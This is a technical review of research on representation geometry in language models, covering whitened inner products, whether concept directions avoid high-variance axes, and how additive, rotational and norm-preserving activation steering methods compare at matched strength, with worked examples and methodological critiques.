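For example, let $\Sigma$ have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their causal inner product is 100/100 − 1 = 0. Whitening turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose ordinary dot product is also 0.

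Acharya and colleagues tested whether this geometry helps transfer concept directions from one language to another. They fitted a rotation between the two languages' spaces, with and without whitening, and compared the transferred direction with the one found in the target language. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening gave the better match in 50.3% of cases. A control that kept the variances in $\Sigma$ but replaced its axes with random ones did better in 51.0% of cases. They attribute any benefit to dampening high-variance directions in general, but both results are about what chance would produce.

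A possible reason is that $\Sigma^{-1}$ suits differences between output embeddings better than directions in hidden states. If $W$ is the matrix with the output embeddings as rows, adding $u$ to the final hidden state changes the token scores by $Wu$, ignoring the final rescaling. The dot product of the score changes caused by $u$ and $v$ is $u^\top W^\top W v$, which contains $\Sigma$ rather than its inverse. Using $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the most weight to the directions that affect the scores least.

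### Where concept directions lie

Acharya and colleagues used the same experiments to make a broader claim, spectral anti-concentration, that concept directions in hidden states lie mostly away from the high-variance axes of $\Sigma$. They extracted 27 concepts, such as past tense and male–female, from word pairs. For each concept direction, they added up the share of its squared length along each axis, from the highest variance to the lowest, and plotted the running total against the axes' cumulative share of the variance. Their score is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, and a negative score means the direction lies mostly along low-variance axes.

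The average score was −0.282, and it was negative in all 17 models. But random directions also have negative scores, because they spread their squared length evenly over all axes while the variance is concentrated in the first ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, half of the axes contain about 74% of the variance but only half of a random direction's squared length. Random directions score −0.175 in this model, concept directions from differences of means score −0.272, and linear probe weights score −0.185. The probes are meant to be an independent check on the effect, but here they score almost the same as random directions.

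A second measure, which includes a random baseline for every model, is the share of variance the axes have covered by the time they contain half of a direction's squared length. This share was clearly higher for concept directions than for random ones in 14 of the 17 models, practically the same in Llama-3.2-3B, and lower in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE. Anti-concentration is therefore common in these models but not universal.

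Differences between the output embeddings of paired words showed the opposite pattern. They lay more along high-variance axes than random word pairs did in all four models tested. Acharya and colleagues suggest that transformers rotate meaning into low-variance directions while processing a text. A simpler account is possible. Suppose a change $v$ in the hidden state should raise the score of one token by 1, lower another's by 1 and disturb all other scores as little as possible. The least-squares solution is

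$$v = (W^\top W)^{-1}(\gamma_+ - \gamma_-) \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\gamma_+ - \gamma_-).$$

If the two output embeddings differ by (10, 1) and the variances are 100 and 1, the solution is proportional to (0.1, 1). The high-variance axis accounts for 99% of the difference's squared length but 1% of the solution's. Both patterns could therefore result from how the last layer turns hidden states into scores.

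"High-variance" here refers to output embeddings, so these results don't show whether concepts avoid the rogue dimensions or the dominant principal components of the hidden states themselves. Saglam and colleagues did measure hidden states, using scientific abstracts from six fields, and found that fewer than 10% of the principal components often accounted for 90% of the variance. This doesn't contradict anti-concentration, because they measured the variation within each field, not the directions in which the fields differ.

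Acharya and colleagues also conclude that steering along low-variance axes should disturb a model's language less. They split each concept vector into a part along the 10% of axes with the highest variance and a part along the 10% with the lowest, and added each part separately. In Gemma-2-2B, at a steering strength of 20, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. The high-variance part also raised perplexity more in both Llama models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. The researchers chose which strengths to report after seeing the results, which makes the comparison less reliable.

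In Gemma-2-2B, the top axes contain 39.8% of the variance and the bottom axes 1.6%, so some difference in their effects is also expected. If nothing altered the added vector before the output, a vector of a given length would change the token scores about five times as much along the top axes as along the bottom axes. Less disturbance is useful only if the steering still changes the concept by as much.

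### Adding a vector changes the angle and the norm

Let a hidden state have norm $r$ and cosine $c$ with a unit steering direction $s$. Adding $\alpha s$ changes its component along $s$ from $rc$ to $rc + \alpha$ and leaves the perpendicular part, of length $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$, as it was. The new norm $r'$ and cosine $c'$ are

$$r' = \sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha rc + \alpha^2}, \qquad c' = \frac{rc + \alpha}{r'}.$$

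To reach a target cosine $\gamma$, the component along $s$ must be $\gamma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the perpendicular part. Solving for $\alpha$ gives the formula that Aparin and Gaintseva use:

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right), \qquad \frac{r'}{r} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

For a given starting cosine, the coefficient needed to reach a target cosine is proportional to the hidden state's norm. If two tokens both start with a cosine of 0.1, one with norm 50 and the other with norm 100, reaching a cosine of 0.5 requires a coefficient of 23.7 for the first and 47.4 for the second. Both norms grow by 15%.

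| Coefficient | Token of norm 50: cosine | Norm afterwards | Token of norm 100: cosine | Norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7 | 0.50 | 57 | 0.32 | 105 |
| 47.4 | 0.73 | 72 | 0.50 | 115 |

Ordinary additive steering uses one coefficient for all tokens, so it rotates hidden states with small norms more than those with large norms. The effect is moderate for generated tokens, whose norms in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 12.5%. If steering raises an average token's cosine with the steering direction from 0 to 0.5, tokens with norms one standard deviation above and below the average reach 0.46 and 0.55, respectively. With Gemma's CV of 21%, they reach 0.43 and 0.59. An attention sink with a norm 50 times the average would reach only about 0.01.

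### Rotating instead of adding

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate hidden states within a fixed plane. One axis, $b_1$, is the concept direction. The other, $b_2$, comes from the first principal component of the concept directions found at different layers, with its overlap with $b_1$ removed. With $p$ for the part of the state $h$ inside the plane, a rotation to the angle $\theta$ gives

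$$h' = h - p + \lVert p\rVert(\cos\theta\, b_1 + \sin\theta\, b_2).$$

Rotating a state within the plane preserves its norm and its component outside the plane, which limits the strength of the intervention. Suppose a state of norm 50 has the part (3, 4) in the plane, where the first coordinate is along the concept direction. Rotating that part fully towards the concept gives (5, 0), which raises the state's cosine with the concept only from 0.06 to 0.10.

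Vu and Nguyen point out that adding a vector before RMSNorm is a rotation in the plane containing the state and the concept direction. This is true of the next sublayer's input, but not of the residual stream. Their method rotates the normalised copies that the sublayers take as input, so it doesn't rotate the stream directly.

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the whole hidden state towards the concept along the shortest path on the sphere. If $\theta$ is the angle between the state's direction $u$ and the concept direction $s$, moving a fraction $t$ of the way gives

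$$u' = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,s,$$

and multiplying by the original norm restores the length. A state of norm 50 perpendicular to the concept, rotated a third of the way, gets a component of 25 along $s$, while the rest of the state shrinks from 50 to 43.3. Adding a vector would have left the rest at 50 and lengthened the state to 57.7.

A gate sets the fraction $t$. It leaves a state alone if the state already points far enough towards the concept, and otherwise rotates it more the further it points from the concept. You et al. report these percentages on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. "Additive steering" is contrastive activation addition, one of their baselines.

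| Model | Method | Multiple choice, average | True × informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Additive steering | 40.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Additive steering | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 77.8 |

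The last column multiplies the share of free-form answers judged true by the share judged informative. In Llama, the gain in this product came entirely from more informative answers, since the share of true answers fell slightly, from 82.3% to 82.1%. Additive steering also raised the product a little in Llama, although You et al. write that it consistently lowers it.

The improvement in multiple choice is large, but the comparison changes two things at once, because Spherical Steering replaces addition with rotation and also adds a gate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) has the same problem. It found that the best directions for probing a concept differ from the best ones for steering it, even when steering uses rotation instead of addition. But the gate made the intervention stronger along some directions than others, and the study did not test a version without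 the gate.

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) also preserves the norm and intervenes only in layers selected for how well they distinguish the classes. All three methods rest on the assumptions that direction carries the concept and that changing the norm can only do harm. The probe results support the first assumption, but the second needs a test that varies the norm alone.

### Six methods at matched strength

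Aparin and Gaintseva ran such a test in their seven models, on the four datasets they had used for probing. They computed each steering direction as the difference between the average hidden states of 256 positive and 256 negative examples, and intervened at 75% depth. The six methods differ in how they treat the norm and whether they bring every token to the same cosine:

| Method | Norm | Cosine with the concept |
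|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | Changes | Varies by token |
| Fixed addition, renormalised | Preserved | Varies by token |
| Matched addition | Changes | Same for all tokens |
| Rotation to a target cosine | Preserved | Same for all tokens |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Preserved | Varies by token |
| Rotation to a target cosine, then scaling by β | Multiplied by β | Same for all tokens |

For methods whose cosine varies, they set the strength so that the average cosine matched the target. They then measured task success, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 general-knowledge questions.

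Renormalising after fixed addition made little difference to task results or perplexity at most strengths. Preserving the norm therefore doesn't by itself make steering more stable. Rotation by a fixed angle also preserves the norm, but at high strengths it raised perplexity much more than renormalised addition did.

Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to how each method distributes the turning across tokens. Attention sinks may account for much of the effect. A coefficient of 58 turns a perpendicular state of norm 3,000 by about one degree, while a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other state. Later layers rely on sinks, so rotating them that far could do a lot of damage. The paper doesn't report a test that leaves first tokens unsteered, which would be an easy way to check this.

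The norm mattered more when every token had the same target cosine. At high targets, matched addition usually kept perplexity much lower than rotation and preserved more general knowledge, although both gave each hidden state the same direction. The scaling experiment systematically varied this difference in norm. The middle columns show perplexity as a multiple of its value without steering, and the last two show the average change in task performance in percentage points.

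| Target cosine | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target cosine of 0.7, making the states 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.8. Over the whole range of β, task performance changed by at most 2.5 points. The longest states had the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons at this target, though the stated design of seven models, four datasets and two folds would give only 56.

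The finding matters less in practice than the factor of 1.8 suggests. Even the improved perplexity is over 80 times the normal value, so the model produces very poor text. A target of 0.3 gives most of the task gain, and at that strength the norm changes perplexity by only about 1%.

Other evidence favours preserving the norm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a paper on steering models away from several kinds of harmful content, reports an ablation in which a norm-preserving rotation worked better than a matched additive update. The best choice may therefore depend on the task and the steering strength.

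### Why might longer states help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm partly sets a token's "representational capacity". At a fixed norm, a strong concept leaves less room for everything else the model needs to write fluent text, and a larger norm would leave more. This is a hypothesis, since they measured perplexity rather than capacity.

The difficulty with multiplying all hidden states by β is that RMSNorm rescales them, so the next sublayer reads the same input for every β, and the concept takes up the same share of that input. In a pre-norm model, the multiplication has the same effect on the predictions as dividing the outputs of all later sublayers by β, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in RMSNorm.

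This suggests a different explanation, in which the extra length protects what the model had already computed from the damage that steering causes downstream. Strong steering gives the later sublayers inputs unlike any from training, which probably disturbs their outputs. The same disturbance turns a longer state through a smaller angle. If these outputs add up to a perpendicular vector of length 60, they turn a state of norm 100 by 31 degrees and one of norm 120 by 27 degrees.

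At the weakest steering, a target cosine of 0.1, the later outputs should be nearly normal. Longer states slightly raised perplexity there, from 1.10 to 1.12 times its normal value. This gives some support to the turning-angle account, because weakening useful outputs should raise perplexity. But neither account explains why renormalising fixed addition made so little difference, even though it removes a similar increase in norm at the same average cosine.

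Steering at other depths would help decide between the two accounts. If the turning-angle account is right, longer states should help less towards the end of the network, where fewer outputs remain to be added, and should not help at all if researchers replace the later outputs with those from an unsteered run. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one layer per model, built all their directions from differences of means, and tested only truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The best β at high strengths was the largest they tried. Matched addition lengthens a perpendicular state by 40% at a target cosine of 0.7, so testing larger values of β would show whether the benefit continues up to that length or peaks before it.
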